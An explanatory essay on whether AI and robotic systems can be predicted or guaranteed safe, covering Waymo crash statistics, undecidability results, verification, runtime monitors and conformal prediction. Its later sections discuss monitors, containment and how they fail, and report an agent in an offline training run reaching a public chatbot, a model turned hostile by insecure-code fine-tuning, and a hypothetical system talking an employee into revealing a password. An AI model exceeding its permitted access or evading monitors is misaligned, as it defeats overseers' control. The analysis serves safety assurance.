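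Laboratory trials can also hide the consequences of failure, because somebody usually puts the objects back before the next attempt. A robot that breaks a plate in a home has to continue on a floor covered in fragments, which it may never have encountered in training. Some of a robot's mistakes, such as spilling boiling water, cannot be undone, whereas a person can reject a chatbot's bad advice before acting on it.

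### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Driverless cars are robots with learned components, and they have a much longer public record than household robots. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how much driving it would take to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse takes *n* miles without a death, where

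$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take them 8.8 billion miles and 400 years, because they would have to drive until about 96 people had died.

The 275 million miles is a minimum, and it is enough only if nobody dies. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles after one death and 578 million after two. The calculation also assumes that the fleet is a single system that doesn't change. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety from fatal crashes before release, though a few million miles without failure could provide useful evidence about injuries.

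Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. That almost matches RAND's number, but the record includes fatal crashes. NBC Bay Area reported one in San Francisco as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo, and another vehicle then hit and killed him, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). In a third fatal crash, after the June cut-off, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into a Waymo's path, according to Alvarez's *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (2026).

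Leaving crashes that other drivers caused out of a fleet's record would be unfair unless they were also left out of the human figures. At RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. But this figure isn't directly comparable with a fleet's record, because RAND counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while a fleet's record includes every fatal crash that involved one of its cars.

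*Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), counts crashes in this second way. Its data for human drivers on ordinary roads in Waymo's areas contain 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers would have about six in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo had exactly two before July 2026, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 6% chance, approximately, of having two or fewer. With the other benchmark, which gives an expected three, the chance is 43%. Waymo's record is therefore encouraging when compared with the expected six, but almost uninformative when compared with the expected three. One more fatal crash that these reports missed would weaken the case on both benchmarks.

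### What Waymo's record can show

Less severe crashes are common enough to give clearer results. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study from Waymo, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, a suspected serious injury or an airbag deployment. Collisions between vehicles at intersections with a reported injury were 96% less frequent (95% interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more frequent, although that doesn't rule out a small increase in a rare type.

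Teoh and colleagues, who work outside Waymo, checked its crash record over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Driverless operators must report scrapes that human drivers never would, so the three researchers read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They judged 78% of 736 crashes, from all operators, too minor to report. Waymo's cars had 64 driverless crashes that met or might have met this standard, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with an interval from 60% to 75%.

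The same study's estimates become much less certain when the data are split into smaller groups. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes, and with one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Waymo had no fatal crashes during the study, but the human rate would predict only 1.1 over that distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have none about a third of the time.

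Waymo's newer figures are larger, but they come from the company itself and aren't a peer-reviewed update. They show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than the human benchmark, and 95% fewer with serious injury or death, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, but its size depends partly on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo reasonably adjusts its benchmark for unreported crashes and for the parts of the city where its cars drive most. The two analyses also cover different periods and areas. Both find that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes, but a developer who quotes the percentage without the benchmark leaves out much of what determines it.

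Empty cars also complicate injury figures, because they have no occupants to injure. The preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types and severity of crashes, which doesn't require mileage. In its severity comparison, somebody was injured in 14% of crashes involving an empty driverless car, 44% of those involving an occupied one and 66% of human drivers' crashes. Empty cars explained about 42% of the apparent gap between driverless cars and human drivers, but they don't explain the lower total number of crashes that Teoh and colleagues found. Jang also found that companies often tow a driverless car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Counting every tow as a serious crash made reversing accidents look ten times as prominent as they were among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing accidents remained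 in the serious group.

A buyer can't predict from this how another company's car will behave. Jang notes that only a few operators publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for most fleets. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. They found it competent in 6 of 14 driving skills and estimated one crash every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the average human rate. The test conditions differ from those of a taxi service, so the result can't be compared directly with Waymo's, but it shows why no single safety record applies to all driverless cars.

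Waymo's total also combines miles from different versions of its system, because the company changed its technology and moved into new areas while the miles accumulated. Earlier studies found crash rates 64% and 55% below those of human drivers, and Teoh and colleagues take their own figure of 68% as a sign that the company has maintained safety through these changes. This evidence about how well Waymo manages updates gives some reason to trust the next version, but that version starts with no miles of its own.

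## Is it impossible in principle to predict a learning system?

With enough money and time, a developer could drive the next version of a driverless car for hundreds of millions of miles before selling it. But some mathematicians and AI researchers argue that the behaviour of learning systems would stay partly unpredictable no matter how much the developer spent. The argument is much older than current AI.

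### Wiener and Samuel

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise. The dispute resumed in the journal *Science* in 1960, when both sides now had a learning program to discuss.

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who had founded the study of control in animals and machines, opened this debate. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. His main evidence was a program that played checkers. The program scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as the pieces gained or lost and how freely the remaining pieces could move, and played the highest-scoring move. From time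 to time it reviewed past games and changed the weights to fit the games that ended in a win. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener wrote, it could clearly outplay its programmer, although it remained clumsy in the endgame.

The engineer Arthur Samuel, who had written a program of this kind at IBM, reported the same result in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. His program reached it in 8 or 10 hours. Samuel had given the computer the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors, but he had not known how much each factor should count, or even whether it should count for or against a move.

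But Samuel rejected Wiener's conclusion. In his reply that September, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions the machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or follow from those by rules the programmer specified.

So Samuel and Wiener agreed about what the program could do but disagreed about what counts as putting something into it. Someone who types 7,919 × 6,841 into a calculator has put in everything that determines the answer, 54,173,879, but probably doesn't know the answer beforehand. In the same way, Samuel can be right that the weights followed from his rules and the games played, even if, as Wiener held, he could not have written them down in advance.

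Samuel's account of intentions fits newer systems less well. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model then praised Hitler in some of its answers. Those answers followed from the model, the data and the training procedure, but it would be strange to call them the researchers' intentions, even subsidiary ones.

In comments drafted two decades later, Samuel (1981) held to his view, accusing Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and of blaming computers for human failings. But whether makers can foresee what their machines will do is a separate question from whether the machines are dangerous or who is to blame for them.

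Wiener's claim about foresight was more modest than people sometimes assume. He allowed that, in principle, we may only be able to build machines whose behaviour we can eventually understand, but he worried that the understanding might come too late. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. His example concerns how quickly we can understand a machine, whereas claims that prediction is impossible in principle come from the theory of computation.

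### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. The question of whether a program will stop is called the halting problem. To see why no program can always answer it, suppose somebody had written a perfect checker, *H*. We could then write a program *D* that takes the text of any program and uses *H* to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If *H*'s answer is "stops", *D* runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", *D* stops. When *D* is given its own text, *H*'s answer about *D* is therefore wrong, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

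The same difficulty affects questions about harm. Take any program *P* and hide it inside a loan program, *W*. When an application arrives, *W* runs *P*, and if *P* ever stops, *W* approves a loan of €1 million to whoever applied. If *P* never stops, *W* never approves anything. Therefore

$$W \text{ misbehaves} \iff P \text{ stops}$$

If a checker could tell, for every possible loan program, whether it would ever make such a loan, it could also tell whether any given *P* stops. Turing proved that nobody can write a checker that does this for every *P*.

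For example, *P* might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Christian Goldbach suggested in 1742 that there is no such number, and his conjecture has gone unproved for more than 250 years. A checker would have to settle the conjecture to certify this one loan program. Running the program wouldn't settle it, because a program that has approved no loans after a year might still approve one tomorrow.

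Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. His theorem concerns properties of what a program does, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. (Properties of the program's text, such as its length, are easy to check.) The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives the theorem a prominent place in his case that AI is unpredictable, citing it in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) as one of several established impossibility results close to his subject.

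Other researchers have proved similar results about learning itself. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems, reports that no general procedure can decide whether a learning algorithm will always underfit a dataset, that is, fail to capture its patterns however long it trains. The survey also mentions an extension of Rice's theorem to robot programs, which implies that no general method can verify while a robot is running that its behaviour is ethical and legal.

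### Why a developer may still be able to check one system

These results are all about methods that must work for every program, but many individual programs are easy to check. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) accepts that people can verify a fixed tic-tac-toe program from its source code. The board has nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions, and a computer could check the program's reply to each one almost instantly.

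Developers also choose which program to write. Suppose the bank's developer gives *W* the same last step as the earlier loan program, so that every approval above €20,000 is referred to an officer. *W* then can't approve a €1 million loan, whether or not *P* stops, and the developer can know this without settling Goldbach's conjecture. The extra step doesn't ensure that applicants get an answer, but a time limit on *P* would.

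A checker can also be designed to approve a program only when it finds a proof that the program is harmless, and otherwise to report "not proven". If its proofs are sound, it will never approve a harmful program, but Rice's theorem implies that it must turn away some harmless ones. Many programming languages already work this way. They reject any program in which the compiler cannot confirm that each operation will get the right kind of data, including some programs that would have run without error.

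### Decidable, but far too large to list

A frozen language model is much more limited than an arbitrary program. It accepts a limited number of tokens, does a fixed amount of calculation for each new token, and stops at a maximum length that the developer sets. If the developer also fixes the random choices and the order of the arithmetic, the model is equivalent to a finite table with one answer for each input. If a program can settle a question about one answer, a computer could in principle settle it for every answer by going through the whole table.

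The table is far larger than the list of 10²⁶ possible loan applications, though. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of inputs exactly 1,000 tokens long is

$$(10^5)^{1000} = 10^{5000}$$

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each had checked a billion inputs a second since the Big Bang, together they would have checked fewer than 10¹⁰⁷ by now. A thousand tokens is a few pages of text, and many models accept far more.

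The halting problem changes in the same way once memory is limited. A deterministic computer with a fixed amount of memory and no outside input either stops or eventually returns to an earlier state and then repeats itself forever, so waiting long enough would show whether it stops. But even 300 bits of memory, less than this sentence takes up, have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, so the wait could be far too long to be practical.

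Brcic and Yampolskiy put such obstacles in a separate category, intractability, for problems that are solvable in principle but need more resources than anyone has. Intractability describes a frozen model better than undecidability does, and the distinction matters because a cleverer method can sometimes overcome intractability. In the simplest kind of loan model, a positive weight on income means that a higher income always raises the score, so a developer can establish this for every possible applicant by checking that one weight.

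An agent can write files, run programs and use the results in its next step. With unlimited time and storage, it could run any program, so the halting problem would apply again. Limiting its steps and storage removes the problem in theory, but a limit of a billion steps still leaves far too many possibilities to list.

### When running the program is the only way to predict it

We can calculate how far a dropped ball falls in three seconds without first working out where it was after one second or two. The formula ½*gt*² gives 44 metres directly, ignoring air resistance. Stephen Wolfram has argued that many processes have no such shortcut, and calls this computational irreducibility. His best-known examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a rule sets each cell's colour in the next row based on its current colour and those of its neighbours. For some rules, the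 only known way to find the millionth row is to calculate the 999,999 rows before it.

Even if a computation is irreducible, a developer can predict what a frozen model will do by running a copy, if the copy finishes before the real decision. Irreducibility matters when running the copy takes too long, as Wiener feared, or when the result depends on things nobody can simulate in advance, such as what a customer will type next.

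It also does not rule out less detailed predictions. Yampolskiy quotes work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who looked for simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of complicated ones while ignoring what individual cells did. They found that some irreducible processes become predictable at this coarser level. The loan model's overall error rate is a coarse description of this kind.

A prediction can also fail because the system reads it. A two-line program could read a forecast of its next action and then do the opposite. Any forecast it reads will be wrong, but someone who kept the forecast secret could predict the program perfectly. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite a similar result in economics, that a computer cannot perfectly forecast an economy whose participants know its forecasting program. These limits do not depend on how complicated the system is.

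### Predicting something smarter

Yampolskiy's own proof concerns a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. He argues that a person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the system. By definition nobody is, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions. He concludes only that people cannot predict the system's specific actions "precisely and consistently", even if they know its final goals. He accepts that they may do better than chance.

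The step from predicting to being as smart is doubtful. Suppose the superintelligence is frozen and deterministic, and its developer runs a copy on tomorrow's input tonight. The developer will know tomorrow's decision without having become any cleverer. Yampolskiy could reply that the developer and the copy together are as smart as the system. But then the proof applies only to people without computers, and the developers of a superintelligence will have computers. (His 2020 paper does describe the control of deterministic systems as much easier and "theoretically solvable".)

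Predicting a choice can also take less skill than making it. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's next move when only one move is legal. Sometimes a person can predict a property of an answer without being able to find the answer. For example, someone who can't factorise 8,051 can predict that the two factors a competent program returns will multiply to 8,051, and can quickly confirm this when it returns 83 and 97.

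The proof is also weaker than it looks. At most, it shows that a person cannot predict every decision, which means only that there is at least one decision the person cannot predict. The system might still be predictable 999 times in 1,000. Yampolskiy and Brcic concede much of this in their survey. They mark the proof as not rigorous, question the definition of "superhuman" and note that the proof leaves room for imperfect but sufficiently precise predictions. They say it is still a question how much predictability would be enough.

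A system doesn't need superior intelligence to be unpredictable. The checkers program surprised its maker without being generally smarter than him. Yampolskiy himself quotes the observation that a system less capable than people overall may still be unpredictable if it searches among options people find hard to think about. He suggests that surprise grows roughly in proportion to the gap in intelligence, but offers no measurements.

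### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

In chess, people often know who will win without knowing how. The Elo rating system turns the difference *d* between two players' ratings into the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

If one player is rated 800 points above the other, *E* is 0.99. A spectator who barely knows the rules can use the two ratings to predict the winner correctly nearly every time, without foreseeing any of the moves. Yampolskiy agrees that results can be predictable in this way. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue and of AlphaZero, a later game-playing system, did not know which moves their programs would make, but they could predict that the programs would try to win.

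Predicting the outcome may be enough for a game, since the rules forbid every harmful way of winning. A household robot has no such rules unless somebody supplies them. Its owner may correctly predict that it will bring the tea but not that it will push a child out of the way to do so. Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable result and that most of them are unsafe. This worry is better founded than his proof, and it doesn't depend on the robot being smarter than its owner. Predicting the outcome also assumes that we know what the system is trying to achieve. Such a prediction would have failed for the delivery robot, because it had learned to go to the end of the corridor instead of to the green door.

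People can also predict some things that even a very capable system will not do. In one example Yampolskiy cites, chemists know enough about chemical reactions to be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Such predictions are safest in fields that people understand thoroughly. Human psychology is less well understood, so a system that works by persuading people might find methods that nobody would have recognised in advance. The limits that chemistry places on a system are therefore no reason to think it cannot talk an employee into giving it a password.

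Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This follows only if some of the unexpected actions the system might take are harmful and nothing will stop them. Nobody could predict a checkers program's moves, but the program was harmless because it could only move pieces on a board.

### Can anyone contain a system they cannot predict?

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem to argue that people could not reliably contain a superintelligence. Brcic and Yampolskiy summarise the claim this way: people cannot prevent such a system from harming them by recognising its intention ahead of time, because no procedure can decide whether complex programs are harmful. The argument centres on a program like the loan program *W*, with harm to people in place of the €1 million loan. This program runs another and harms people only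 if the other one finishes.

The argument shows that no guard can judge every program correctly. It does not rule out a guard that blocks whatever it cannot prove harmless, though such a guard would also block some useful and harmless behaviour. The mathematics also has little to do with intelligence. The hidden program can be a few lines long, and the same theorem implies that nobody can write a perfect checker for word processors.

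A superintelligence would still be much harder to guard against than a word processor, for a reason the theorem doesn't cover. Any proof of harmlessness relies on assumptions about the world, such as which messages can reach which people. A capable system could look for a case where those assumptions are false, much as an attacker looks for a change to a few pixels that makes an image model give a different answer.

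No general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs satisfy some stated standard of acceptable behaviour. Gabriel Melo and colleagues accepted this undecidability result in 2025, but argued that developers don't have to start with an arbitrary model and could build systems from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned. In their view, alignment should come from the design and not from attempts to impose it on a finished model. They also proposed requiring every system to reach a final state after a finite number of steps. The developer then knows from the start that the system stops, so the halting problem is no longer an obstacle.

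This answers the objection from computability, but practical difficulties remain. A system that always stops may still have 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, too many to test one by one. Some properties can also hold for every part but not for the whole. A payment program that can never transfer more than €20,000 at a time could still take €950,000 from one customer in fifty transfers of €19,000, unless it also tracks and limits the total. Stopping can also be dangerous, since a driverless car's program would meet the requirement even if it ended while the car was in the middle lane of a motorway.

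The proposal also depends on having useful operations with proven properties. The last step of the loan program qualifies, because it compares a number with €20,000 and a person can see everything it does. A neural network with billions of learned parameters doesn't qualify until somebody finds a property worth having and a way to prove that the network has it.

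## What can a developer guarantee?

Researchers can prove useful properties of some neural networks, mostly small ones. For larger systems, a developer usually has to make a weaker claim or base the guarantee on something other than the model. The table lists the main options, roughly from strongest claim to weakest.

| Kind of assurance | Example of a claim | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
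| Proof about a network | Every applicant within a stated range of incomes and debts gets a loan | The computer runs the network as the mathematics describes it |
| Proof about effects | The chance that the robot scalds someone is below one in a million per year | A mathematical model of the kitchen includes everything that matters |
| Limit enforced during use | The robot can always stop before it hits something | The sensors, the brakes and the stopping rule are right |
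| Average success rate | At least 90% of the predicted ranges will contain the true value | New cases come from the same source as old ones |
| Forecast of rare behaviour | The riskiest of 100,000 requests will get a harmful answer about one time in 60 | A trend in a small sample continues |

### Checking every input at once

Consider a loan network with two inputs, the applicant's income *a* and debts *b*, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. It calculates

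$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2a - b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ a + b - 1), \qquad \text{score} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

and approves the loan if the score is above 0.5. The developer wants to prove that it approves everyone with an income between 0.7 and 0.9 and debts between 0.2 and 0.4. That range contains infinitely many possible applicants, but the developer can cover them all by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers.

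The lowest value of *h₁* is 2 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 1.0, and the highest value of *h₂* is 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3. The score is therefore at least 1.0 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. This bound is below 0.5, so the proof fails, even though the lowest score anyone in the range can get is 0.8. The bound is too low because it combines *h₁* at an income of 0.7 with *h₂* at an income of 0.9, and no one can have both incomes.

Splitting the range fixes this. For incomes from 0.7 to 0.8, the score is at least 1.0 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. For incomes from 0.8 to 0.9, it is at least 1.2 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The network therefore approves everyone in the range.

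Real tools use more elaborate shapes than ranges, but *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same principle. Each step of the calculation must produce a shape that contains every output the network could give. If the whole shape has the desired property, so does the network.

Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about one fixed network, but such proofs can require too much computation. Each unit like *h₁* can be either zero or positive, so a network with 60 of them has up to 2⁶⁰, or about a billion billion, combinations to consider. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Tools for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete. If they work correctly, they never prove a false claim, but they sometimes fail to prove a true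 one.

### What verification tools can handle

Verification tools compete every year on a shared set of problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. In the 2026 competition, the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94% (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. Many of the image problems had a time limit of 100 seconds.

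The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier, and some of its properties allowed only one pixel to vary. Most properties of image models concern small changes, for example that the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range. Other problems involved a 13,000-parameter collision-avoidance network for aircraft and a network that estimates how long an aircraft part will last.

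The competition also included two vision transformers, image models with the same basic design as language models. Their developers cut them down to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters because transformers are hard to verify. The two models label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A proof that tiny changes to one photograph won't change its label doesn't show how the model would label a different photograph of the same animal.

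Verification tools also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. The runner-up had none, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Verification methods often assume exact arithmetic, but real networks use rounded numbers, so a borderline result can depend on the software and the chip. The organisers eventually want every tool to output its proof so that a separate program can check it.

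Verifiers can so far handle only fragments of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies claims about individual attention layers, the parts of a model that relate tokens to one another. It tested the second layer of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, while allowing changes of size 0.001. Its method certified 47.9% of the queries, compared with 0.2% for an established method, but even certifying all of them would not have shown what GPT-2 writes.

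Somebody also has to state the property in a form a computer can check. "The score is above 0.5" is easy to state formally, but "the agent does not mislead customers" isn't. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports on attempts to translate plain-language requirements into a formal planning language. Of the translations, 96.1% were grammatically correct, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. Even a sound checker gives false assurance if the rule it receives is mistranslated. None of the studies in the survey combined soundness, completeness and the ability to handle large systems.

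### Proofs about the world

Proving that a network approves a loan does not prove that the borrower will repay it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes proving claims about a system's effects as well as its outputs. To do this, the developer needs a mathematical model of the system's surroundings that covers every future effect relevant to safety and errs on the side of caution.

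The paper argues that testing alone cannot provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of release. The paper also compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a deeper theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for better theory, but nobody yet has a reliable theory of how customers or hackers behave.

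A proof about a model of the world applies to the real world only if the model's assumptions hold there. Suppose the kitchen robot's developer assumes that the friction coefficient *μ* between finger and cup is never below 0.3, and proves that pressing with 5 newtons per finger always holds a 300-gram cup. If grease lowers *μ* to 0.1, the cup slips even though the proof is correct. The developer could instead assume only that *μ* is never below 0.1, but then each finger must press with 14.7 newtons, which might crush a paper cup. If the model allows for enough possible conditions, the robot may have no permitted way to pick up the cup.

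A supporter of the proposal can reply that testing also relies on assumptions, mainly that test conditions resemble real use. The assumptions in a world model are at least written down, so others can challenge them. This reply is strong for a factory robot that handles known parts, but weaker for a general assistant, whose world model would have to include the people it talks to.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put the idea into practice with a £59 million programme. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. In late 2025, the programme moved £18 million from specialised AI systems to verification tools. Its director, David Dalrymple, who was also the 2024 proposal's first author, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected general AI models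 to gain many of the needed abilities soon anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement to run powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The programme now mainly builds tools that AI agents can use to write software together with proofs that it is correct. A small separate program can check the proof, so people who receive the software do not have to predict or trust the agent that wrote it. They still have to check that the specification and its assumptions describe what they want. The proof covers only the finished software, so it does not limit what the agent does while writing it.

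### Limits that hold whatever the model does

A developer can also limit a system's actions without proving anything about the learned part. One way is to add a runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that checks actions during use and can block or replace them.

Suppose a learned controller drives a household robot that takes *t* = 0.2 seconds to react and then slows down by *a* = 2 metres per second every second. From speed *v*, the distance it needs to stop is

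$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 1 metre per second, that is 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 metres. Before passing on a command, the monitor calculates whether the robot could still stop in time after carrying it out. If not, the monitor hands over to a fallback controller, a simple program that brakes. If the robot starts where it can stop in time, and every permitted command leaves it able to do so, it will always be able to stop in time. This holds even if the learned controller issues random commands.

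But the monitor depends on the robot's sensors. If they report that an obstacle is 50 centimetres away when it is 40, a robot moving at 1 metre per second will hit it at about 0.45 metres per second. The rule may also be wrong. It assumes that obstacles stay still, but a child walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second covers 70 centimetres in the time the robot takes to stop. The developer can allow for both problems with a larger safety margin, but the robot will then move more slowly and may refuse to go through a narrow doorway. The rule also does not prevent the robot from spilling boiling water.

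*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) mentions several monitors that apply explicit rules to the actions of language-model agents. Such a rule can block a payment to an unknown account, but it cannot reliably recognise a misleading sentence. Developers can use a second AI model for that, but it will make mistakes too. Suppose the agent misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks and the monitor misses one case of misconduct in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail once in a million tasks. But two models with similar training may well miss the same things, which would make joint failures more common.

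A monitor that only raises an alarm does not set a firm limit either. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

In an essay on 10 October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued for firm controls outside the model. He wants companies to treat advanced models as they would powerful employees who might make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. He thinks companies should decide for themselves what a model may access and do, and make sure the model cannot override those limits (NDTV Profit, 2026). He also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task, according to *Nadella wants an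 emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026). Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells cloud and security products to companies that would need such controls, but the argument is still good for actions that fixed rules can describe.

### A success rate that holds on average

Suppose the bank wants to tell borrowers how long they will take to repay. No monitor can make a forecast correct, but conformal prediction can turn it into a range with a stated success rate. The developer runs the finished model on 99 repaid loans that were not used in training, called calibration cases, and records how far off each forecast was. If the 90th smallest error is five months and the model forecasts 24 months for a new borrower, the developer reports a range of 19 to 29 months.

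If the new loan comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all the errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true repayment time. In general, with *n* calibration cases and a permitted failure rate of *α*,

$$P\left(Y \in C(X)\right) \ge 1 - \alpha, \qquad C(X) = \{\,y : s(X, y) \le s_{(k)}\,\}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

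Here *X* is the new case, *Y* is its true answer and *C(X)* is the reported range. The function *s* measures the error, *s₍ₖ₎* is the *k*-th smallest calibration error, and the brackets around (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) mean rounding up. With 99 calibration cases and *α* = 0.1, *k* is 90.

The method works with any model, however complicated, and requires little beyond the calibration cases. Ladner and colleagues list a verification tool that uses a version of it on larger networks, though the guarantee is then only probabilistic. A bad model still reaches the 90% rate, but its ranges are too wide to be useful. A higher rate takes more calibration cases, and the developer needs at least 999 to promise 99.9%.

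The 90% is an average over all borrowers. If nine in ten are salaried and the rest are self-employed, the ranges could be right 95% of the time for salaried borrowers and only 45% of the time for self-employed ones, and the overall rate would still be 90%. The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With any particular set of 99 loans, the long-run success rate will typically be between 84% and 95%.

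The guarantee also requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to have arrived in any order. Loans from before and after a sharp rise in interest rates are not exchangeable. The developer can recalibrate on recent loans, but has to wait to see whether borrowers repay them.

### Forecasting what the test did not show

Conformal prediction is little help with behaviour so rare that it never appears among the calibration cases. By the rule of three, a model that gives 1,000 harmless answers in testing could still have a failure rate of 0.3%, and widely used language models answer billions of requests a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from a small test by measuring how close each request came to causing harm.

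A request that gets a refusal today might still get a harmful answer one time in 10,000. Jones and colleagues call this its elicitation probability. Developers can measure it by asking the same thing many times, or sometimes calculate it directly from the probabilities the model gives to tokens. The researchers found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. If *Q(n)* is the probability that only one request in *n* reaches, then approximately

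$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

The developer estimates *c* and *k* from the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one request in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in *n* then reduces −ln *Q* by a third. The formula predicts that the riskiest of 10,000 requests will get a harmful answer about one time in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one time in 60.

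The researchers tested this on four Anthropic models with requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the single riskiest request, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A forecast that is off by a factor of ten can still help a developer decide what to fix before release, but the developer could not put it in a contract.

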